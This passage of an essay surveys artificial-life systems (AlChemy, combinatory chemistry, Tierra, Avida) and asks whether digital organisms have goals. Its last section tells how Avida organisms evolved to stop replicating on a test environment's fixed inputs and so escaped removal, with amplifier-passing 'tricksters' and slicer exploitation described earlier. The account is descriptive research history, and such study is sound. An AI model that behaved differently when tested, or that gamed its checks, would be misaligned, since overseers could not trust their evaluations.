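The level 1 experiments tested preservation more directly. Mathis and colleagues banned copying, let organisations form, and then swapped ten functions for random new ones. In separate trials, they changed only the random order of collisions. They repeated each change seven times and measured how many kinds of function the altered soup shared with the unaltered one. One organisation returned to nearly the same set of functions after both changes. Another, which had not been very stable before the changes, often ended up with a different set, sometimes with no overlap. A third sometimes recovered from the swap, but always drifted into a different stable set when the order of collisions changed.

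Level 2 turned out to be rare, at least when the organisations came from different soups. The researchers combined 455 pairs and ran each combination for a million collisions:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---:|
| Neither organisation survived in recognisable form | about 68% |
| One displaced the other | about 27% |
| Both persisted | about 5% |

Fontana and Buss were right that organisations can combine, but in most of the pairs tested, the two organisations destroyed each other. The experiment did not cover combinations that form within a single soup, where the two organisations would have developed together and might be more compatible.

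The most damaging result for the claim that AlChemy's outcomes are generic is that they depend on how the random starting functions are generated. The original program generates functions that often have a long series of inputs. Mathis and colleagues wrote a second generator that builds bushier expressions, and compared the two in 25 runs each, with a filter that banned copying. The original generator again led to varied organisations, but with the new one the soups quickly filled with identity functions. These could not have spread by copying, but other collisions kept producing them, and they were nearly inert because the filter cancelled most of their reactions. Self-maintaining organisations are therefore common under the original conditions, but a description of those conditions has to specify how the random functions are generated.

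### Conserving the material

AlChemy also differs from chemistry in that each successful collision creates a molecule out of nothing, and the program then deletes another at random. Kruszewski and Mikolov (2020), in *Combinatory Chemistry*, objected that this deletion disturbs the soup arbitrarily. They also pointed out that AlChemy excludes programs that never finish, and that its higher levels appeared only after the experimenters intervened.

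Their alternative uses three basic functions, or combinators, called S, K and I. K is A(2,1) from the family above, and I is the identity. S takes three inputs, f, g and x, and applies f(x) to g(x). Longer expressions are combinations of these three letters. In ordinary logic, S copies x so it can use it twice, but in combinatory chemistry the expression must take the second x from the soup. If none is available, the reaction cannot happen. K discards an input, which returns to the soup. Every reaction therefore conserves the number of each letter. Expressions also join and split at random, though at a much lower rate in the later version.

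Each reaction carries out a single step of simplification, so an expression that never finishes can keep reacting. Let A stand for SII. The expression AA then goes through this cycle:

1. S acts on its three inputs, I, I and A. The expression takes another A from the soup, becomes IA(IA) and releases the S.
2. The first I returns its input, which leaves A(IA), and the soup gains an I.
3. The second I does the same, which leaves AA, and the soup gains another I.

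The expression is AA again, and one A from the soup has become S, I and I. Kruszewski and Mikolov compare this to metabolism, since the expression takes in material, breaks it down and ends up unchanged. If the soup runs out of A, the cycle stops, and a random split may destroy the expression.

The 2020 experiments used 10,000 combinators and needed help from the program, which assembled missing ingredients below a certain size from loose letters. Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021), in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, removed this help and used a million combinators, starting with only single letters. In one run, three types of structure appeared: some that maintained themselves like AA, some that grew longer with every cycle, and one that reproduced. The reproducing structure consists of two copies of a six-letter expression. In each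 cycle, it takes three more copies from the soup, uses two to build a second structure and breaks the third down into letters.

The self-reproducer needed a scarce six-letter ingredient and died out about a fifth of the way through the run. It reappeared later, completed two cycles of reproduction and vanished again. The growing structures survived shortages better because a random split often leaves a shorter piece that still works and can grow again. In some of the 2020 runs, a growing structure competed with the self-reproducer for ingredients and drove it to extinction.

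This result complicates the picture from AlChemy's level 0, where copying seemed to be the natural outcome unless somebody prevented it. When copying uses up material, a structure that can survive being broken may do better than one that reproduces. But the result comes from small soups in which the necessary ingredient was rare, and Kruszewski and Mikolov expect reproducers to recover from shortages in larger soups.

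### Steering AlChemy towards arithmetic

The 2025 study *Prebiotic Functional Programs* tested whether AlChemy could produce specific target functions. In lambda calculus, numbers are also functions. The number 3, for example, applies its first input three times to its second. The main targets were addition and the successor function, which adds one to a number. The study also tried a function that adds two.

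Functions such as successor have a disadvantage in AlChemy because they do not reproduce themselves. Applying successor to 3 produces 4, not another successor function. If such a function appears, random deletion will probably remove it before anyone observes it.

The researchers therefore added functions they had designed, called amplifiers, to the soup. Each amplifier contains a test for the function it acts on, such as whether that function turns 2 and 3 into 5. If the function passes, the amplifier returns copies of it, and otherwise the amplifier returns a copy of itself. AlChemy's usual procedure is unchanged, and no separate program scores the population.

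In a first experiment, the researchers placed a few successor functions in soups of 5,000 functions. When amplifiers made up at least 10 per cent of the soup and successors more than 0.16 per cent, about half the runs ended with successors making up over 20 per cent of the population. Without amplifiers, no run reached that level.

They then removed the successors and started with only S, K, I and amplifiers. Successor functions appeared reliably in 16 runs of a million collisions each. Addition was harder to produce, and in 1,000 soups without extra help it appeared only once and soon disappeared. The researchers then added a fourth ingredient, P, which makes addition when it acts on the successor function, along with amplifiers for both successor and addition. Many of another 1,000 runs produced addition. Finding the successor first had made addition much easier to find, although the researchers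 had chosen P to provide exactly that step.

The starting ingredients also mattered here. When the researchers replaced S, K and I with random functions, the successor function evolved fewer than five times in over 1,000 runs. Amplifiers can multiply a useful function only after it has appeared. Because random deletion also removes amplifiers, the researchers added more every 100,000 collisions.

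Amplifiers also multiplied functions that passed a test without doing what the researchers intended. The researchers called these functions tricksters. For example, a function that always returns 5 passes the test of turning 2 and 3 into 5. Tricksters spread because many functions besides addition can give the one answer the test rewards, not because they intend to deceive. The researchers reduced the problem by rejecting functions that ignored their inputs, among other checks.

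The tests amount to a stated objective, which the designers put inside the soup's own molecules instead of in a separate scoring program.

### Does a level 1 organisation have a goal?

A level 1 organisation has at least an apparent goal. Describing an organisation as trying to preserve itself is useful for the one that returned to almost the same set of functions after losing ten, but less useful for those that drifted into something unrelated when only the order of collisions changed.

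Such an organisation also persists for a different reason than the primes in the prime-number soup. The primes last because nothing happens to them once they have formed. In an AlChemy soup of 1,000 functions, a function lasts about 1,000 collisions on average before random deletion removes it, so a million collisions replace the soup's contents about a thousand times. An organisation that remains after that has lasted because its members kept producing one another, and it would disappear if they stopped. It therefore has conditions of viability, which do not depend on how an observer describes it.

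That still falls short of an internal objective. If random deletion removed every A(2,1) from the example above, A(3,2) would sooner or later act on A(4,3) and produce another. The same collision would produce A(2,1) even if the soup already contained hundreds of copies, so what looks like repair does not depend on a shortage. The system has no mechanism that detects the shortage or ranks a soup with A(2,1) above one without it. Making the organisation maintain a different state would require replacing its functions, which would make it a different organisation.

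Even implicit fitness applies only loosely to a level 1 organisation. It can displace another organisation, as the paired soups showed, but it has no offspring, so there are no varied descendants for selection to act on. Some theorists, including those who work on chemical organisation theory, think self-maintenance is still enough for a basic kind of goal. On the stricter definition, the nearest thing to an objective in any of these AlChemy experiments is the amplifier, which distinguishes success from failure and acts on the difference. But its designers wrote it by hand, and it would have disappeared from the soup without regular replacements.

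## Tierra: evolution with no stated objective

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had worked for years in tropical forests, created Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") around 1990. He was less interested in the origin of life than in the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution roughly 600 million years ago in which dozens of major animal groups appeared. Whereas AlChemy and Coreworld started from random material, Ray started with one self-copying program that he wrote by hand. He put it in an empty simulated memory and left its descendants to compete for space and processor time, with no assigned task or score.

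### A computer that tolerates mutation

Tierra is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The real computer treats Tierra's programs as data, so they cannot spread like a virus. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes two features of Tierra's machine language, both borrowed from molecular biology, that help a mutated program keep working.

Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, each five bits long. Living cells build proteins from a similarly small set of 20 amino acids. Redcode, the language of Core War, has only ten kinds of instruction, but most of them also contain numbers, such as the address to copy from. Counting every combination separately gives about 100 billion instructions. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to build them in a register, a small store inside its processor. To make the number 4, it sets the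 register to 0, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and then shifts the bits left twice, doubling the number each time.

The other feature is addressing by template. Most machine languages identify a place in memory by its numerical address, but a Tierran program searches for a pattern. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve as the symbols 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped. Ray compares this to two proteins that bind because their surfaces fit together. If the search finds no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the jump has no effect and counts as an error.

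The first language Ray tried worked, so he couldn't say which of its features evolution needed.

### Space, time and death

Tierra's soup is an area of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has its own simulated processor and a block of this memory, and it can claim a second block for its offspring. No other organism can write to those two blocks, but any organism can read or run the instructions in them.

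A scheduler called the slicer gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. The experimenter decides how the length of a turn depends on the organism's size. Equal turns favour small organisms because they have less to copy. Turns proportional to size remove this advantage, and turns that grow faster than size favour large organisms.

Another part of Tierra, the reaper, starts to delete organisms when they fill about 80 per cent of the soup. It always deletes the organism at the top of a queue, and newborn organisms join at the bottom. An organism moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, unless the one ahead has made more errors. It can move down by successfully running either of two instructions that often fail. The risk of death therefore rises with age, and faster for organisms that make many errors. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves its code there.

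Mutations come from three sources:

- **Background flips:** about once every 10,000 instructions run, a random bit somewhere in the soup changes.
- **Copying errors:** one bit changes for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. An organism of 80 instructions therefore has a copying error in about one of every 12 to 31 offspring.
- **Faulty execution:** an instruction occasionally gives the wrong result. For example, the one that adds 1 to a register may add 0 or 2.

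### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray wrote the ancestor to help debug the simulator, and it does nothing except copy itself. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are do-nothing symbols arranged in twelve groups of four. Some groups label a place in the program, and the others specify which label a search or jump should find.

| Instructions | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Label 1111: beginning of the organism |
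| 4–22 | Code that measures the organism |
| 23–26 | Label 1101: start of the reproduction loop |
| 27–39 | Code that claims memory, calls the copy routine, divides and repeats |
| 40–43 | Label 1100: start of the copy routine |
| 44–74 | Copy routine |
| 75–78 | Label 1110: end of the organism |
| 79 | Spare instruction that separates it from the next organism |

The copying cycle has six steps:

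1. The program searches backwards for 1111 and works out the address at which it begins.
2. It searches forwards for 1110, which gives the address just after that label, 79 places from the beginning. It adds 1 to include the spare instruction, subtracts the starting address and gets its size, 80.
3. It claims a free block of 80 instructions.
4. It calls the copy routine by searching for 1100. The routine copies one instruction at a time while a counter runs down from 80, and it returns when the counter reaches 0.
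5. It runs the divide instruction, which turns the new block into an independent organism with its own processor.
6. It jumps back to 1101 and claims another block. Its registers still hold its address and size, so it doesn't measure itself again.

The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. Copying instructions accounts for nearly 800 of these steps, because the loop runs ten instructions for every one it copies. A soup that starts with a single ancestor fills after about 400,000 steps, when it holds about 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring.

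### The first parasite

Instruction 42 is the third symbol of 1100, the label on the copy routine. Flipping its lowest bit changes it from 0 to 1, so the label becomes 1110, which also marks the end of the organism.

An organism born with this mutation measures itself incorrectly. Its forward search stops at instructions 40 to 43 instead of continuing to 75. The address after the false label is 44 places from the beginning, and the organism adds 1 to get a size of 45. It therefore claims only 45 places and copies only instructions 0 to 44. The offspring has all the code for measuring itself, claiming memory and dividing, but only the first instruction of the copy routine.

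The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it still contains the call that searches for 1100. If an ancestor is close enough, the search finds the ancestor's copy routine, and the offspring can run it. The offspring's processor runs the routine with the offspring's address and size in its registers, so the routine copies the offspring, not the ancestor. Control then returns to the offspring's code, and the offspring divides and starts again. The result is a 45-instruction parasite that breeds true. It directly harms its host only by competing with it.

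Flipping one particular bit of the ancestor's 400 produces this mutation. At the copying error rates above, that should happen once in every 5,000 to 12,500 births, or about every 4 to 10 million steps, and background flips make it somewhat more frequent. This is roughly consistent with Ray's observation that parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps.

The parasite has much less to copy, so it needs little more than half as many steps as its host to reproduce. When both get equal turns, this is a large advantage as long as hosts are plentiful. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy routine to use it. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do in standard ecological models.

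The parasite also changed which hosts survived. Ray put together a community of self-copying organisms of twenty sizes and turned mutation off. After 30 million steps, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, including the parasite's.

### Resistance, capture and cheating

Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a few times and then died out. In the same test with two ancestors, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. When resistant hosts dominated a soup, they could keep parasites out for long periods, although new ones kept appearing.

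Occasionally, a parasite of 51 instructions invaded the host. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others whose origin Ray could not trace. Fourteen other parasites of the same size failed to invade the same host, so its success depended on the particular change and not the extra length.

Another kind of host, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, used parasites' processors to copy itself. It was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Two of the changes were essential. First, its copy routine ended by jumping into its own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that had called it, so a parasite's processor that entered the routine did not return to the parasite's code. Second, the hyper-parasite measured itself again after every reproduction. When the captured processor ran this code,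 it replaced the parasite's address and size in its registers with those of the hyper-parasite, and from then on it made copies of the hyper-parasite.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a soup of closely related organisms. One type that evolved among them, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, it jumped to a label at the end of an organism instead of the beginning. If a similar organism lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour, and the processor continued into the jumping organism's opening instructions. Without such a neighbour, it failed to reproduce. Ray thought this arrangement spread because it helped the organisms become shorter. Their labels had shrunk from four symbols to three, which left only eight possible labels, and relying on neighbours let the organisms use some labels for two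 purposes.

A cheater of just 27 instructions then appeared. When it lay between two members of a group, it received the processor passing from one to the other. It put its own address and size in the registers and sent the processor on to the next organism, whose code then copied the cheater. The sequence from the ancestor to the cheaters took about a billion steps.

Once parasites were present, the soup could evolve even with mutation switched off. The parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between organisms, possibly because they could not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

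Evolution also improved the copying process. Under selection for small size, the shortest organism that could reproduce without help had 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps for its first copy, which made it about 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. It used single-symbol labels and had no separate copy routine. Its divide instruction came near the beginning, so the first attempt always failed because there was no offspring to release. After copying, the program returned to its beginning, and the same instruction released the finished offspring. Other runs with the same settings stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, even when Ray let them continue much longer.

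### Ray's case for self-made fitness functions

Ray's theory of why Tierra produced such variety started from his complaint that organisms under artificial selection are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". He described fitness under artificial selection as global, because the simulator that does the copying applies one standard to every candidate. In Tierra, where organisms copy themselves, he called fitness local because it depends on each organism's surroundings.

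He added that local fitness can change in kind. At the start of a run, an organism succeeds by copying itself efficiently. Once a parasite appears, success also depends on exploiting others or avoiding exploitation. Ray compared this to single-celled algae living before anything ate them, when success depended on turning sunlight into new cells. If one variety started to engulf its neighbours, selection would begin to favour features for catching cells and avoiding capture. Each new way of life gives other organisms something new to adapt to, and Ray expected this to increase diversity and complexity.

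Ray took part of this analysis from Peter Cariani, who had studied emergence in robots. Cariani considered the highest form of emergence to be the appearance of new criteria for judging performance. He warned that a device able to create its own criteria might be of little use to its makers, because its criteria could differ from theirs. Ray believed Tierra's organisms had achieved the highest form of emergence, because fitness in Tierra came to include exploitation and defence.

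The parasite experiments support Ray's claim that fitness is local. The same 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone, but it persists indefinitely among ancestors and soon dies out between two resistant hosts. No fixed score for the parasite's code could give all three results. Ray didn't plan for parasites, and nothing in the simulator rewards parasitism as such.

But "no stated objective" did not mean that Ray left success undefined. The slicer's rule had a strong influence on the size of the organisms that evolved:

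| Slicer setting | What happened to self-replicators |
|---|---|
| Favours small organisms | They shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30 |
| Neutral | They stayed in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800 |
| Favours large organisms | They usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000 |

Some organisms evolved to exploit the rule for allocating processor time. In one run of 15 billion steps, the slicer gave each organism time in proportion to the memory it held, which should have made size irrelevant. An organism present at the end had only 36 instructions, but it doubled its measured size before claiming memory and so received a block of 72. This gave it twice the processor time that its real length warranted. Its copy loop had changed to reduce the counter twice for every instruction copied,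 so it stopped after 36. The loop also copied three instructions per round, which meant fewer jumps and tests. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling.

The reaper, which killed organisms at the top of a queue, also created selection pressures. An organism had to reproduce before it reached the top, and errors moved it up faster. In a newly filled soup, most organisms reproduced only once before dying, so speed and reliability mattered from the start.

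Memory protection determined which survival strategies were possible in Tierra. Organisms cannot destroy one another by overwriting code, as programs in Core War can, but they can run one another's code. The parasite, the hyper-parasite and the cheater all depend on this. If Ray had also protected code from being run by other organisms, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced. The search distance also limited how far a parasite could be from its host. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions can occur.

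Ray built in several general pressures, and the organisms' interactions determined which programs succeeded under them. He was right that he had not written the fitness function for parasitism, but no organism had chosen or stored a standard of success either.

### What the parasite's strategy consists of

The parasite's 45 instructions are the ancestor's first 45 with one bit changed, and none of them is specific to exploiting a host. The parasite finds a host's copy routine with the same call that the ancestor uses to find its own. Whether that call leads to ordinary reproduction or parasitism depends on where the nearest 1100 template is.

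Parasitism in Tierra is a case of implicit fitness, since lineages with parasitic code spread when hosts are common and shrink when hosts are rare. The parasite itself has no alternatives to rank. It doesn't compare hosts, look for a richer part of the soup, or try another method when a call fails.

The hyper-parasite works in the same way, though it looks more purposeful. It measures itself after every reproduction, without testing whether a parasite is present. Because it does this whichever processor is running its code, it happens to capture the processor of any parasite that runs that code.

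The counter in the copy loop is the closest thing the organism has to a check on an outcome. The organism tests whether the counter has reached 0 and, if so, stops copying. Its behaviour depends on an internal value, but the test only marks the end of a task and does not rank one result above another. A mutation could change when the organism stops, and selection would then determine whether the change spread.

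### Networked Tierra

Tierra's organisms adapted to one another in elaborate ways, but most of them did not become more complex. Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, blamed the simple environment. On a single computer, a more complex program takes longer to copy, so it cannot beat a program of 20 to 60 bytes that just copies itself quickly.

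Ray proposed connecting thousands of computers whose owners would donate spare processing time. The time available on each machine would vary with its owner's habits and usually increase at night. He imagined organisms migrating around the planet to stay on its dark side and evolving senses to find idle machines. He hoped this would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion. People could then search the results for useful software, much as their ancestors had domesticated wild plants and animals. They would breed the promising programs and remove their ability to reproduce before selling them.

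Ray's team ran tests, reported in 1998, on a network of about 150 computers. Tierra stopped running on a computer whenever its owner was active, and organisms that arrived during that time were lost. At random intervals, the system also killed every organism on a computer, so a lineage that never moved would eventually die out. The team had therefore built in a strong pressure to migrate.

The starting organism was a program run by ten processors at once, which Ray called cells. Two reproductive cells each copied half of the program. Eight sensory cells each collected data from a different computer, then compared the results in pairs until one computer remained. They favoured computers with high processor speed relative to the number of cells already there, and the organism sent its offspring to the one they selected.

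This is a narrow internal objective, which nothing in the original Tierra had. The organism ranks eight possible destinations by a stored rule and acts on the result. If the rule favoured crowded machines, the organism would send its offspring to those. But the objective is not intrinsic, because Ray's team wrote the rule.

The sensory system was faulty at first, and evolution usually removed it within a day. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes a typical descendant that had lost the genes for sensing and had 256 identical reproductive cells, the most the system allowed. It used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its program. After reproducing, it moved to a computer whose address it had read from a random place in memory. Choosing a destination at random was good enough when the alternative was a sense that used a lot of resources and gave poor information.

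Once the team repaired the faults, the sensory system survived indefinitely. Organisms kept both kinds of cell, usually 4 to 32 of each, instead of growing to the limit. Ray (1998) also reports in *Functional Sensory System* that genes were sometimes duplicated, with one copy working in the reproductive cells and the other in the sensory cells, and that the copies then gradually diverged. Biologists consider this process important in the evolution of complex organisms.

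The rules for choosing a computer also evolved. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) found that the organisms used a variety of methods to seek out processor time. This is the closest Tierra came to an intrinsic objective. If a mutation made organisms rank computers by a different quantity, and it spread because it helped them reproduce, evolution would have supplied part of the objective. This would not be true of a mutation that only made the original ranking faster. Even a mutation that changed the quantity would have altered an existing ranking, which is easier than producing one in an organism that had none.

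The network did not produce a Cambrian explosion. The team had hoped that organisms would evolve more kinds of cell, but the number rose from two to three at best. Ray explains in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory cells had split into two groups, each doing part of the original job. He called this the first indication that the approach could work, but he also wrote that digital evolution had a very limited record of accomplishments. No evolving program had contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He saw no evidence yet on whether digital evolution could come within a few orders of magnitude of biological evolution's achievements or would fall short by ten.

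## Avida: evolution with rewarded tasks

Tierra's organisms had no task except to reproduce. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, kept the self-copying programs but gave them tasks. An organism that performs one, such as adding two numbers, receives extra processor time, so it can copy itself sooner. Avida therefore has a stated objective, but its organisms still reproduce by running their own code. Experimenters can compare what they reward with what spreads.

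Adami, a physicist, thought of Tierra as a proof of concept. He said in the magazine article *Digital Evolution* that he wanted an experimental system he could use as the biologist Richard Lenski used the bacterium *E. coli*. The team would leave early versions of Avida running overnight and find in the morning that a programming error had sent evolution in a strange direction. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Avida lets researchers choose the tasks, set the consequences of performing them and collect detailed data on the population.

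### Separate memories on a grid

Each Avida organism has its own memory, which by default other organisms cannot read, write to or execute. This rules out the parasites that appeared in Tierra. A program that loses its copy routine cannot use a neighbour's, so it leaves no offspring. Organisms still affect one another by competing for space and processor time.

Avida's organisms live on a grid, one to a cell. The best-known experiment, described in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), used a grid of 3,600 cells. When an organism divides, Avida puts the offspring at random in one of the eight neighbouring cells or in the parent's own cell, and any previous occupant dies, even if it is the parent. Tierra's reaper removed organisms sooner if they made errors, but here an organism's age and errors don't affect its risk of death. A lineage keeps its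 share of the grid only if it reproduces at least as fast as its neighbours.

Avida's language has 26 instructions and, like Tierra's, uses templates for jumps. The ancestor has 50 instructions, but only 15 of them do the copying. The other 35 are repeats of an instruction that does nothing, which leaves room for new code. Each instruction has a 1 in 400 chance of changing when the organism copies it. Each offspring also has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. For the ancestor, these rates average 0.225 mutations per offspring.

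### The merit rule

Avida shares out processor time in proportion to two numbers multiplied together, the length of an organism's program and its merit. Including the length means that a long program isn't at a disadvantage merely because it has more to copy. Merit starts at 1, and each task the organism performs multiplies it by a fixed factor. The expected replication rate, which Lenski and colleagues call fitness, is therefore:

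replication rate = (program length × merit) ÷ steps needed to reproduce

The ancestor runs 189 instructions to produce an offspring. Avida measures time in updates, and in one update the organisms run an average of 30 instructions each. In a grid full of ancestors, each one therefore reproduces about every 6.3 updates.

Suppose a mutant of the same length performs a task that doubles its merit, but its new code raises the number of steps it needs to reproduce from 189 to 209. It now runs almost 60 instructions per update and reproduces about every 3.5 updates, 1.8 times as fast as its neighbours.

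This advantage lasts only while the neighbours cannot perform the task. Once the mutant's descendants fill the grid, they all have a merit of 2, so each is back to 30 instructions per update and reproduces every 7 updates, slightly more slowly than the ancestors did. Every organism now meets the stated objective, but none gains an advantage over the others by doing so. Selection would still keep the task in the population, because a mutant that lost it would be at a disadvantage.

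### Nine logic functions

In the 2003 experiment, the tasks were nine logic functions. An organism takes in 32-bit strings and outputs another string. If the output is the correct answer to one of the functions, Avida raises the organism's merit. An organism can earn each reward only once in its lifetime.

Only one of the 26 instructions, called nand, performs logic. It compares two strings and writes a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function by combining nand operations. For a function that needs at least n of them, the reward multiplies merit by 2 to the power n:

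| Function | The output has a 1 wherever | Nand operations needed | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NOT | X is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | X and Y are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | X and Y are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | X is 1 or Y is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | X or Y is 1, or both are | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | X is 1 and Y is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | X and Y are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | X and Y differ | 4 | 16 |
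| EQU | X and Y are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs both NOT and EQU has a merit of 64. One that performs all nine has a merit of 2 to the power 25, or about 33.6 million. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) describes these nine tasks as Avida's default environment.

EQU, short for "equals", is the hardest. One way to compute it is as follows, using strings of four bits in place of 32. Let X be 1100 and Y be 1010:

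1. Apply nand to X and Y. The result is 0111.
2. Apply nand to X and the result of step 1, which gives 1011.
3. Apply nand to Y and the result of step 1, which gives 1101.
4. Apply nand to the results of steps 2 and 3. This gives 0110, which has a 1 wherever X and Y differ.
5. Apply nand to 0110 and itself, which reverses every bit and gives 1001.

X and Y match in their first and last places, so 1001 is correct. Avida also rewards each of the four intermediate results if the organism outputs it. Step 1 produces NAND, step 3 produces OR_N, and step 4 produces XOR. Step 2 produces OR_N with X and Y swapped, which Avida treats as the same function. Code for these easier functions can therefore form part of the code for EQU.

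Avida's rewards are harder to earn by accident than the one-answer test that some AlChemy expressions passed by a trick. Avida checks all 32 bits of the output and gives no reward if any bit is wrong, so a program that always outputs the same string will almost never earn one.

### How EQU evolved

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know how evolution could produce a complex feature that depends on many parts. They filled 50 grids with identical copies of the ancestor and ran each for 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. The ancestor could perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could enable it to perform even the simplest one. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and that program could not reproduce.

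Even so, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. To find out whether the rewards for simpler functions had helped, the researchers changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---:|---:|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

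The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent was not statistically significant.

When only EQU earned a reward, none of the populations evolved it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Their programs tended to be shorter, so generations passed more quickly. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and organisms that were part of the way to EQU had no advantage.

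Avida recorded every birth, so the researchers could trace the ancestry of any organism. They studied one population in detail, counting a step each time an offspring on the winning line of descent differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half. One of these, step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this damaged program, and the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU.

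The harmful mutation might have come just before a very good one by chance. To check, the researchers took the first organism that performed EQU and reversed the mutation from step 110. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation was necessary in that program. The merit rule explains why the line recovered so quickly. Losing NAND halved the organism's merit. The next mutation multiplied merit by 32 for EQU but divided it by 4 because it destroyed AND, which left merit at four times its level before the harmful mutation.

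EQU depended on much more than those two mutations. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with an instruction that did nothing, and 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so selection had kept most of them because the organisms were already rewarded for those functions.

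The other populations took very different routes, reaching EQU after 51 to 721 steps. In five of the 23, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that could lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because in that theory complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer for their question about biology, but it also means that the experimenters supplied both the reward for EQU and a graded series of rewards leading up to it. Evolution found the programs and the order in which to acquire the functions, but computing them benefited the organisms only because the researchers rewarded it.

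### When the slower program wins

Even among organisms that earn rewards, the one with the highest replication rate does not always win. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations. The two populations in each pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at different mutation rates, the slower one always won once the mutation rate was high enough.

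The slower programs won because mutations harmed them less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fast program makes 15 offspring in the time a slow one makes 10. At a low mutation rate, 90 per cent of the fast program's offspring and 97 per cent of the slow one's still work, so the fast program has more working offspring, 13.5 to 9.7. At a high rate, only 50 and 80 per cent still work, and the slow program has more, 8 to 7.5.

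The replication rate in Avida's formula is the rate for a program that copies itself accurately, but implicit fitness also depends on what happens to the copies. At a high mutation rate, an experimenter who selected only the fastest replicators would choose programs that evolution would have eliminated.

### Ofria's test environment

Ofria encountered a more surprising conflict while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. The account comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories that researchers had mostly shared by word of mouth. The organisers asked for contributions through mailing lists, received 90 and published 32.

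Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from the benefits of performing tasks. He therefore tried to stop replication rates from improving:

1. He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.
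2. Replication rates stayed constant at first, but later began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared not to replicate at all in the test, so Avida left them in the population, where they replicated quickly.
3. He changed the test so that its inputs varied at random in the same way as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test.
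4. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Avida instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, and removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the organisms in the second step to animals "playing dead" in front of a predator. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but the organisms did not need to know that anyone was testing them. Selection had only to act on mutants that differed in how they behaved in the two environments:

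| Replication rate in the test | Replication rate in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than the parent | No faster than the parent | Passes, but gains nothing |
| Faster | Faster | Avida deletes it |
| Faster | No faster | Avida deletes it |
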